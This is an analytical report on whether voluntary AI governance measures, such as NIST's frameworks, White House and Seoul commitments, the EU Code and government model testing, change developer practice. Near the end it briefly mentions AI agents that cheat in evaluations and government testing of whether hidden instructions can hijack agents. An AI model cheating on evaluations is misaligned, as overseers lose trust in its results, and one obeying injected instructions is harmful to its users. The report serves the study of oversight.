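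To establish the claim, someone would have to define adoption and question a representative sample of the 500 companies. The definition could change the answer greatly, because companies can use as much or as little of the framework as they like.

A range this wide could come from a survey rather than a guess. If researchers questioned a random sample of about 80 of the 500 companies and half said yes, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 40 to 60 per cent. But they could then say whom they asked and what the question was. Unless somebody produces such a survey, the claim is unverified and shouldn't count as evidence that the framework works. Even if correct, it would mostly describe retailers, insurers, manufacturers and other companies that buy AI.

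Even a better-documented statistic can easily be misreported. Stanford HAI writes in its chapter highlights that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17% in 2025", and IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, repeats the claim. In the underlying chart, however, 17 per cent is the share of organisations that gave such roles primary responsibility for AI governance, up from 14 per cent the year before. The chart doesn't show how many people held these jobs, so it can't show how fast their number grew.

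### What 161 studies cover

Interviews can show what "influence" means in a company's daily work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies of practitioners. Wesley Deng and eight colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases by keyword and several others more selectively. They followed citations to and from these papers until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed research involving people who work in industry, which excluded papers that just proposed a tool.

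Researchers used interviews most often, in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. They used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26, sometimes combining methods. They reported observing and questioning people at work in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in only two, so nearly all the evidence is what practitioners told researchers.

The studies are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues put the share with American participants at about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, but only nine studies included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict who will repay a loan. The reviewers call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose pace and pressures may differ from those at established technology companies.

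Their collection ends in August 2025, five months before NIST published its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, so it doesn't cover how testers received that draft. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the criteria for inclusion. They therefore know the field well, but they were partly assessing their own work and industry.

### From improvised to routine work

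In studies published before 2023, practitioners often described responsible AI as work that a few committed individuals did when they could. Many had never tested a model for fairness, meaning whether it works worse for some groups than for others. Some found a bias by chance or after an informal conversation with a colleague. Organisations often acted only after outsiders complained.

More recent studies describe regular procedures and specialised jobs. Some companies have set up processes for fairness testing, and some teams look for bias in the training data before they build anything. Staff keep databases of failures that users report. In a few companies, managers now consider good documentation when they judge an employee's performance, so it no longer depends entirely on the employee's conscience.

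Deng and colleagues call this professionalisation, though they accept that it is incomplete. The trend is plausible, but most of the evidence compares different people at different times. For example, a researcher might interview 20 ordinary engineers in 2020 and find that two test for fairness. In 2024, after some companies have hired specialists, another researcher might interview ten specialists and ten ordinary engineers, and find that all the specialists test for fairness but only one of the engineers does. The share of interviewees who test would have risen from 10 to 55 per cent, although ordinary engineers were no more likely to test than before. Hiring the specialists would be a real change, but a much smaller one than that rise suggests.

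Emmanuelle Vaast's study largely avoids this problem because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is better evidence of a shift in attitudes than two separate samples would provide, but it doesn't show the cause, since NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public debate.

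### Company policy and outside guidance

Many practitioners in Britain and the United States said they first took responsible AI seriously when their employer introduced a policy on it or when it became a public issue. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe companies that had turned voluntary principles into compulsory checklists and internal audits. Some had added risk criteria to their purchasing and product development, so a tool had to meet a threshold before they used it.

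There is much less evidence about standards agencies. Deng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ryan and colleagues and by Schor and colleagues, as evidence that practitioners increasingly adapt high-level frameworks, including the AI RMF, and build them into their organisations' practices. This suggests NIST's work reaches some of its intended users, but it doesn't show how many practitioners use the framework or whether they would have made the same changes without it.

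Outside guidance may also reach engineers through company policy. A company's lawyers might put an idea from the AI RMF into an internal rule, and an engineer who followed the rule would cite company policy to an interviewer. NIST's influence would then be larger than engineers realise. But the rule could equally have come from a customer's contract or a competitor's published policy. To find out where it came from, researchers would have to interview the people who wrote it and compare its drafts with the documents those people had read.

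Binding law comes up more in the interviews. Practitioners in several European countries often traced their knowledge of responsible AI to the GDPR, and privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Voluntary government guidance can also have some effect. Studies in Australia found that the government's AI Ethics Principles had influenced what practitioners knew about fairness and transparency, though knowing about a principle doesn't guarantee that they apply it.

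Staff also use outside rules in arguments with their managers. Practitioners often told researchers that they won support for responsible AI by pointing to the risk of breaking a law. Work on making models explainable also gained support in some companies once managers saw that customers wanted it. A voluntary guideline might help an engineer in the same way, but the argument is weaker if ignoring the guideline has no consequences.

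Even a formal requirement may not lead to competent testing. In studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy or discrimination law already applies, organisations often required fairness testing to signal commitment. But they rarely gave the work to people with the necessary expertise, so the testing remained improvised.

### Knowledge, time and abstract advice

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise or training to do responsible AI work well. In several interview studies, people who wanted to use fairness software didn't understand how its measures differed. For example, a hiring tool can do well on a measure that compares how often it accepts men and women overall, but badly on one that compares how often it accepts qualified men and qualified women.

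In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' sex from the data. This often fails because other information, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports club, can reveal an applicant's sex. NIST's guidance could help with such mistakes if it explained which method suits which purpose, but only telling companies to "test for bias" would not.

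More than 120 papers also report that companies give this work lower priority than developing and releasing products. Practitioners in two studies, from 2024 and 2025, said that tight deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. In other studies, managers resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The work is especially hard for small companies, many of which have no dedicated staff and are worried about surviving.

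Surveys find that organisations know about more risks than they deal with. This may be because guidelines can fill gaps in knowledge but can't give teams more time. If a proper evaluation takes three weeks and the product schedule allows four days, clearer instructions might cut the evaluation to two weeks, but the team would still have to skip most of the work unless a manager moved the launch.

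In over 100 papers, researchers found that the available tools and advice were too general for particular products or stages of development. Company guidelines share this weakness with government frameworks. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in Europe and the United States found that organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies because they didn't correspond to particular stages of building an AI system.

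These totals count papers, not companies, and Deng and colleagues do not estimate what share of practitioners face each obstacle. A researcher who has read about tight deadlines in ten earlier studies will probably ask about them in the next one. Still, practitioners described similar obstacles to many researchers over several years. They also had little to gain from admitting that they didn't understand their tools, so these admissions are more credible than a claim to follow best practice.

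### What happens to guidance inside a team

Some teams do get practical help from guidelines. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the People + AI Guidebook, Google's guide for people who design AI products. Practitioners said it alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. This fits the theory that guidance works by supplying knowledge, though the practitioners may have remembered the times it helped better than the times it didn't.

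Teams may have to rewrite guidance before they can use it. In a 2024 study of a fairness checklist, data scientists and product managers changed individual items and incorporated them into their existing tools and routines. A 2020 study had found that practitioners rarely used such checklists in their daily work.

The company with the surgery tool could adapt Measure 2.5 of the AI RMF, which covers validity and reliability, in the same way. It might replace the general wording with an instruction to test every new version on 400 urgent messages and report the results for each surgery. It could then set its release software to block any version without a report. The engineers might follow this rule for years without knowing that it came from NIST, and would truthfully say in a survey that they had never used the AI RMF.

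But the company could also reduce the same sentence to paperwork by adding a "validity and reliability confirmed" box to its release form. A product manager would tick the box for every release, and the company could report in the survey that it used the framework.

Practitioners in several studies worried that their own procedures were turning into this kind of exercise, especially when they lacked time and staff. In a 2023 study of fairness software, many practitioners applied every available measure without understanding which were appropriate, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Such a team can produce a report full of test results, so an outsider who checks only whether a report exists will not notice the problem.

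A worker who understands the problem may still have no power to change the decision. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a 2018 interview with Francine, a user-experience worker at a large business software company. She and some colleagues learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families. When the client asked for help with its software, Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter explaining why they objected to helping.

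Francine's immediate manager supported her, but a senior executive essentially told her to do her job. The executive feared that if Francine could refuse, anyone might stop work over their personal values. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine was relieved not to have to do the work herself, but the company had not dealt with the harm she objected to.

Francine's story is one person's account of one incident, and it doesn't involve an AI standard or, as far as Wong describes it, an AI product. Wong uses it to argue that ethics tools often assume individual workers have more power than they do, and suggests redesigning companies' decision-making processes. NIST's framework covers decision-making, but it gives the responsibility to executives, which might not have helped Francine because an executive made the decision at her company.

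## What developers' published records show

Few of the surveys and interviews reached the companies that build the most capable AI models. But these companies publish a lot, including safety frameworks, reports on new models and accounts of how they have kept promises to governments. Outsiders can compare these documents with what the companies promised or experts advised. The results depend heavily on what researchers conclude when a company has published nothing on a subject.

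### The promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do. The White House described the commitments in about three pages and set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

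*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looks for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

A company scored zero on any item for which the researchers found no public evidence. This rule is harsh because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. A company could, for example, have kept its promise to guard against theft by its own staff without telling anyone.

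Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model parameters. The average was either 17 or 23 per cent, because the researchers' text and tables are inconsistent about Palantir. Most companies scored zero, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

A company's silence is better evidence of inaction when the commitment is to reward outsiders who report faults in a model, because a company has to publicise a reward for it to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34 per cent.

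The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. But half of the 16 companies received full marks because they didn't make models that produce sound or images, so the commitment didn't apply to them. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Some of the promises were too vague to score reliably. Two researchers scored each item independently, and they disagreed about a quarter of the time before settling on a final mark. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

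Companies sometimes said they were keeping a promise when the researchers found that their own documents didn't show it. Meta cited its published material about its models as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers gave no credit for this, because they took the promise to mean sharing more than the public could already see. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for reporting security faults but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

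### What companies disclose when somebody asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a larger scoring project that gives companies a chance to respond. It scored 13 developers on 100 items, from their training data to how they handle misuse. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the drop exaggerates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only nine exactly as they were and made some of the others stricter. They also added companies that had never taken part, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its 2024 model, but not its 2025 model.

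Here too, a company that disclosed nothing on an item got no point. But seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the index, and all 13 could respond to a draft of their scores. These exchanges raised the average score by about ten points.

For the six companies that did not write a report, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 items per company. A zero on an item in a study like this may therefore mean that the company doesn't follow the practice, follows it privately, or described it somewhere the researchers didn't look.

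Asking companies about model security can lead them to disclose more. In the White House study, most companies had published nothing about how they protect their models' parameters. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies had disclosed their security measures, partly because the index had prompted some of them. The two studies covered different companies and used different tests, but at least some of the zero scores in the White House study probably reflected a lack of disclosure rather than poor security.

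This also makes a rising score hard to interpret. Suppose six of ten developers restrict access to their models' parameters, but only three of them say so in public. A study that counts non-disclosure as failure gives the group 30 per cent. If a new law then requires all ten to describe their security, the score doubles to 60 per cent even though no company has changed its security.

The index is more useful for judging how companies report tests, because the report is itself the practice that NIST wants to improve. Wan and colleagues examined each company's main model as of May 2025, eight months before NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark tests. Their results therefore show what developers did without it:

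| What the company published | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| The level of risk it would consider too high | 7 |

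Nearly every company published scores, but very few published what an outsider would need to check them. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a capable model, whereas a bad result on a risk test could help someone sue them. Stanford HAI found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. None of the index's 100 items covers the uncertainty of test scores, so it can't show how many developers published the intervals that NIST recommends.

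The index also fits the theory that buyers can reward good conduct. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks and has reason to ask how the developer trained it. But the first group is small, and one of its members, Amazon, scored only 39.

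### The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company's main promise was to publish a framework for handling severe risks from its most advanced models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have improved a lot by copying their competitors.

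Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the text the companies signed in Seoul, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

They gave no credit for anything a framework left out. This is fairer here than in the White House study, because they were scoring what companies had committed to do, and a framework that omits a subject makes no commitment on it. But the scores can't show whether a company does what it wrote, or does more.

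All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to tell whether a risk had become severe. NIST's AI RMF leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still get a low score on this measure.

Companies have less excuse for the gaps in their management arrangements. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which banks have used for decades and which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing risk. The gap between what the best companies and a typical company had written was also largest in this area. Established models were available, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gaps. Companies may want to keep their freedom to decide. Many wrote that they "may consider" a costly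 step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate".

Such wording also makes it hard to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades a company directly against its written commitments will have to interpret them. One alternative is to turn each commitment into a specific check, as auditors do in finance. If a company promises to restrict access to its models "as appropriate", for example, the reviewer and the company could agree beforehand that a manager must approve each person's access and review the list every month. The reviewer would then check the records against those requirements.

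A broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), reached similar conclusions. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts thought companies had published fuller frameworks but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who could stop a release.

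The experts used their own judgement, so a missing document did not automatically mean a zero. But one indicator was whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to it. Another indicator was whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and a company's grade depends partly on whether it cooperates with that campaign, so the evidence about particular policies is more useful than the overall grade.

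### Reports to the G7

The G7 governments asked companies to describe their own risk management in a common format. Their reporting framework, part of the Hiroshima AI Process, opened in February 2025, and 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round.

According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of how large companies respond to AI risks, reviewers found these reports high-level, inconsistent in coverage, and hard to compare or verify. The reviewers gave a general assessment rather than deducting a point for each omission. Omissions were hard to count because the format let a company describe its risk management without naming any AI risk it faced.

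For instance, a company could write that it "regularly assesses risks and applies suitable safeguards" without saying whether it had considered the theft of its models or how it would prevent that. If the form had separate questions about model theft and the safeguards against it, readers could see from a blank answer what the company had left out.

*Unmitigated?* recommends this kind of link between risks and safeguards, and suggests that companies could report against an existing list, such as the 72 subcategories of the AI RMF. That would make companies' reports comparable, so NIST's framework would be useful even to readers who doubt that it changes what companies do. The G7 released an improved version of its reporting framework in May 2026. A better form can still produce poor evidence if companies copy the same vague sentence into every box.

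### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Code is also voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the Code in full: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Microsoft, which was not in the index, also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta publicly refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney did not sign either.

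Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. This obligation is much firmer than the one companies accepted at the White House, because nobody checked whether they met the earlier one. According to Wan and colleagues, companies that break the EU rules could face penalties under the Act from August 2026.

Even so, outsiders may see less of the results, because the Code encourages companies to consider publishing their documents but doesn't require it. Mistral signed the Code in full, yet the Future of Life Institute ranked it last in July 2026 and urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may have given the AI Office documents that the institute's experts never saw, or it may have had little to give. If reviewers marked Mistral down for not publishing, the score would measure its openness rather than its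 compliance with the Code.

The institute reports that five other companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published new or fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so signing can't be the whole explanation. The laws themselves may have mattered more, including California's SB 53, which applies whether or not a company has signed the Code.

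The clearest sign of the Code's influence is that Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework after the Code listed it as one of the systemic risks that companies must address. Harmful manipulation means using AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. Wan and colleagues see this addition as evidence that the Code affected what companies disclose. One of the index's leaders helped write the Code, which gives him some interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check the match in wording and timing.

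### A promise withdrawn

A company can withdraw a purely voluntary promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for deciding which safeguards its models need. In earlier versions, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

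Anthropic argued that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models will come from companies with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will have less influence over laws and industry practice. This argument has some merit. A promise that a company would probably abandon under pressure also misleads governments that rely on it, so admitting this beforehand may be better. The new policy added roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine.

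Critics think the change removed the most important part of the policy. The experts who advised the Future of Life Institute called it a moving goalpost, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore the commitment. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own promises to pause. Even so, the experts gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, the highest grade of the nine companies. A company can drop a promise that is hard to keep and still get a good overall grade if it does well on easier ones.

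A condition about competitors also becomes weaker as more companies adopt it. Only the company in front can have a significant lead, so if four developers made the same conditional promise, it could require at most one of them to pause. It would require none to pause if they were close together, which is when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies that measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together.

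They had also found that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without explaining why. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change, but it does not stop them from making the change. A company that signed the EU's Code can also rewrite its framework, though it must still satisfy the AI Act.

This episode supports the theory that voluntary commitments fail when keeping them could put a developer behind its competitors. Its implications for standards agencies are less clear, because Anthropic wrote the original promise itself and no NIST document required it. But if a NIST guideline had recommended the same pause, Anthropic could have stopped following it just as easily.

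### Looking for the names of particular standards

Most of these studies measure safety practices in general, and only a few of their items refer to a particular standard or agency. One of the White House commitments was to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, such as the AI RMF. All 16 companies received the point for this commitment because they belonged to the consortium NIST founded around its AI Safety Institute.

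This point was easy to earn, and the researchers didn't assume that members told each other about risks. Only seven companies earned a separate point for belonging to a forum where members did, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn a point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the Safety Institute test their models.

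There is better evidence that companies have adopted Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching information about a file's origin to the file itself. Many of the companies that produce AI images or sound use it. An industry coalition, C2PA, maintains the specification, and each company gains when others adopt it, as with Wi-Fi. But six of the eight companies in the White House study that make image or sound models sat on C2PA's steering committee, so they may have been following a standard they had designed to suit their own plans.

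Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, are easier to verify because an outside body issues them. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and Microsoft later obtained one for its 365 Copilot assistant. A certificate for a service like Bedrock does not have to cover how the company trains a new model or decides whether it is too dangerous to release.

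A mention of NIST in the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53 would be weak evidence of influence, because the law requires each company to describe how it approaches the use of national and international standards. A company's lawyers could add a sentence about the AI RMF to a policy its engineers had already finished. It would be stronger evidence if the company identified a test it had changed and the guideline that led to the change.

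A false claim could have legal consequences, unlike a broken promise to the White House. How much this matters depends on the courts. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

### Why a match does not show a cause

Even when a framework matches a standard perfectly, the company may have followed the practice before the standard existed. The Seoul summit, for example, can't account for all the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. The summit may still have influenced later versions.

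The evidence that the Seoul commitment influenced developers is much stronger for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They published their frameworks in February 2025, just as the deadline they had accepted arrived. Some might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing suggests that the commitment at least made them finish. A voluntary commitment with a clear task and a date can get companies to produce a document, though the low scores show that the document need not be demanding.

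Self-selection is a problem here too. In the transparency index, companies that signed the EU's Code, including xAI, scored 11 points higher on average than those that didn't. But Wan and colleagues had already collected most of their information when the Code appeared, and they don't believe it affected how much the companies disclosed. IBM also accounts for much of the gap. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls from 45 to about 38, which is 4 points above the others' average of about 34.

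The White House study has the same problem. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to what the White House wanted. They had no scores from before the companies signed, so they couldn't measure whether either group had improved.

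Developers can also influence standards. If a committee copies a practice from Anthropic's policy into a standard, a researcher who later reads both documents could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic took the practice from the standard.

Google's change on manipulation is more persuasive evidence of the Code's influence because it came after the Code, closely matched its wording and concerned a risk that many frameworks had left out. But Google's researchers might have been planning it already. To find out, someone would need to see earlier drafts of the framework or talk to the people who wrote it.

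Published records could provide better evidence about NIST's advice on testing, because the transparency index recorded what developers did before AI 800-2. Suppose that by 2027, the number of companies publishing code and prompts for their capability tests rises from two to six of the 13. That could mean the guidance worked, or that companies had become more open about everything. Researchers could compare the change with changes in disclosures that AI 800-2 doesn't cover, such as the energy used in training. If those had also risen by four companies, general openness would be the more likely explanation. If they hadn't risen, it would be more likely that the guidance had contributed, although a customer or a new law might have required the same test details.

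## Cases in which a standards agency tested products itself

Published records rarely show whether a developer changed a test because of NIST's advice. An agency can also influence developers by testing their products and showing the results to them, and sometimes to their customers. NIST has done this with face recognition since 2000. Its AI centre, CAISI, does it with frontier models, mostly in private.

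### Face recognition

A developer that wants NIST to test its face recognition algorithm sends it in as finished software. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using police mugshots, visa pictures and other photographs that the developer never sees. It then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST doesn't set a pass mark.

Some face recognition algorithms compare two photographs, as a passport gate does, while others search a database for one person. A search can miss someone who is in the database or return the wrong person. Developers can make one error rarer by changing how alike two faces must look to count as a match, but this makes the other error more common, so a low rate for one means little without the rate for the other.

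In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported results for 127 algorithms on a database of about 12 million people. When the person searched for was in the database, the best algorithms failed to find them in about 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014 and 5 per cent in 2010.

The tests themselves probably explain little of this. NIST was testing throughout the period, yet the failure rate fell by only a fifth from 2010 to 2014 and then by 95 per cent from 2014 to 2018. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to a switch to deep learning, in which software is trained on huge collections of images to learn which features distinguish one face from another. Universities and technology companies developed the method, and it also improved many kinds of image recognition that NIST didn't test.

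Developers of software that estimates a person's age from a photograph clearly made progress between 2014 and 2024, although NIST ran no tests of it between those years. On the same set of visa photographs, the best algorithm's average error fell from 4.3 years in the 2014 test to 3.1 years in the 2024 test. Estimating age is a different problem from recognising a face, so subtracting one improvement from the other would not show the effect of regular testing.

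NIST's tests may still have helped deep learning spread. Algorithms varied widely in 2018, and a company that kept to older methods would have ranked low in a public table that police forces and border agencies could consult before buying. Voluntary standards often lack this kind of market reward.

Developers also responded quickly to a more specific problem, face masks. In July 2020, NIST reported that masks raised the failure rate of the best algorithms for comparing two photographs from about 0.3 to about 5 per cent. When NIST tested newer software later that year, some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. But airports and phone makers urgently needed software that worked with masks, so developers had a strong reason to work on the problem even without NIST's tests. NIST's results did show buyers which developers had made progress.

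*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 algorithms using about 18 million photographs. In comparisons of two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often if they were Asian or African American than if they were white. Average error rates had hidden this difference. If a passport gate wrongly accepts one in 10,000 white impostors, a hundredfold difference means that it accepts one in 100 Asian or African American impostors.

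Many algorithms developed in Asia did not show this large gap between Asian and white faces. Grother and colleagues suggested that more diverse training data might help. If so, developers could reduce the gap, and a published figure gave buyers a reason to ask them to.

A study of a related technology offers better evidence that publicity changes products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. An earlier academic audit had named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii for high error rates on darker-skinned women. About 15 months later, those error rates had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group, higher than those of the three named companies in the retest.

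This comparison supports the view that public results made the named companies act. But the researchers had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies might also have been improving from even worse scores. The auditors were academics who sought publicity for their findings, so a NIST table that few people outside the industry read might have less effect.

### What text-retrieval tests were worth

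NIST has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) since 1992 to test software that searches documents. It gives research groups a large collection of documents and a set of search questions. Each group returns its software's ranked results, and human assessors judge which of the top-ranked documents are relevant. Few groups could afford to pay people to read so many documents. Research groups can also reuse the judgements to test methods developed after the conference.

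NIST commissioned the research institute RTI International to estimate the value of its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), Rowe, Wood and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they used TREC and what they gained from it. They estimated benefits of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar that NIST and its partners had spent, and credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009.

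Both estimates depend on people's judgements of what would have happened without TREC, and many of those people had benefited from it. Even if they overstated the benefits by a factor of two, the lower figure for value for money would still be about $1.68 for every dollar spent. The estimate for web search is weaker, because search companies had far more data than TREC on what their users typed and clicked, and nobody can observe how much they would have improved by using that data alone.

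TREC supplied something that many developers needed but none had enough reason to pay for alone. Its benefits didn't depend on NIST ranking companies or exposing their faults. A shared set of reliable AI safety tests could be useful in the same way, provided developers wanted to know the results.

### Private tests of frontier models

CAISI can't require a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security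 Testing*.

These agreements give CAISI much better access than the public has. It can test models before and after release, and developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. They also waive terms of service that would otherwise stop testers from probing a model for security faults, according to slides NIST presented in March 2026. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI has separate arrangements with research organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, some of which give it access to private benchmarks.

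Testers need versions with and without safeguards to measure both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Suppose a model without safeguards correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of dangerous chemistry questions, while the version sold to customers refuses nearly all of them. The first result shows what someone who stole the model could get from it, and the second shows how well the product resists an ordinary customer who asks directly. A tester who had only the product might conclude that the model was very poor at chemistry.

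Most of the results stay private. The agreements provide for CAISI to share its findings with the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both can improve their methods. When NIST announced the 40 evaluations, it did not list the models or describe the findings for each. CAISI has published some of its methods, including code for testing whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, and research on agents that cheat in evaluations. It has also published assessments of several Chinese models.

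The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety. The US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A car maker whose model does badly can lose customers even if the car is legal. An AI developer that receives an agency's test results in private learns what to fix but faces no such pressure from buyers.

Publishing an unrepaired fault would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it secret. The case for secrecy is weaker once the developer has fixed the fault. Software companies often let researchers publish a general account at that point. CAISI could publish one too, or report only how many serious faults it found and how many the developer repaired.

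The companies' use of outside evaluators also makes CAISI's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if developers are also hiring others to examine them. One answer is that government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers. The developer also doesn't pay them, although they do depend on it for access.

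### What a repaired fault proves

Some developers have said publicly that government testing led them to fix weaknesses. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes repairs Anthropic made after American and British government teams tested its safeguards. One finding led the company to redesign part of a safeguard instead of repairing a single fault.

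These cases are unusually direct evidence that a standards agency changed a product, because the agency reported a particular fault and the developer fixed it shortly afterwards. A general trend towards better security would not explain why OpenAI repaired those two weaknesses on that day.

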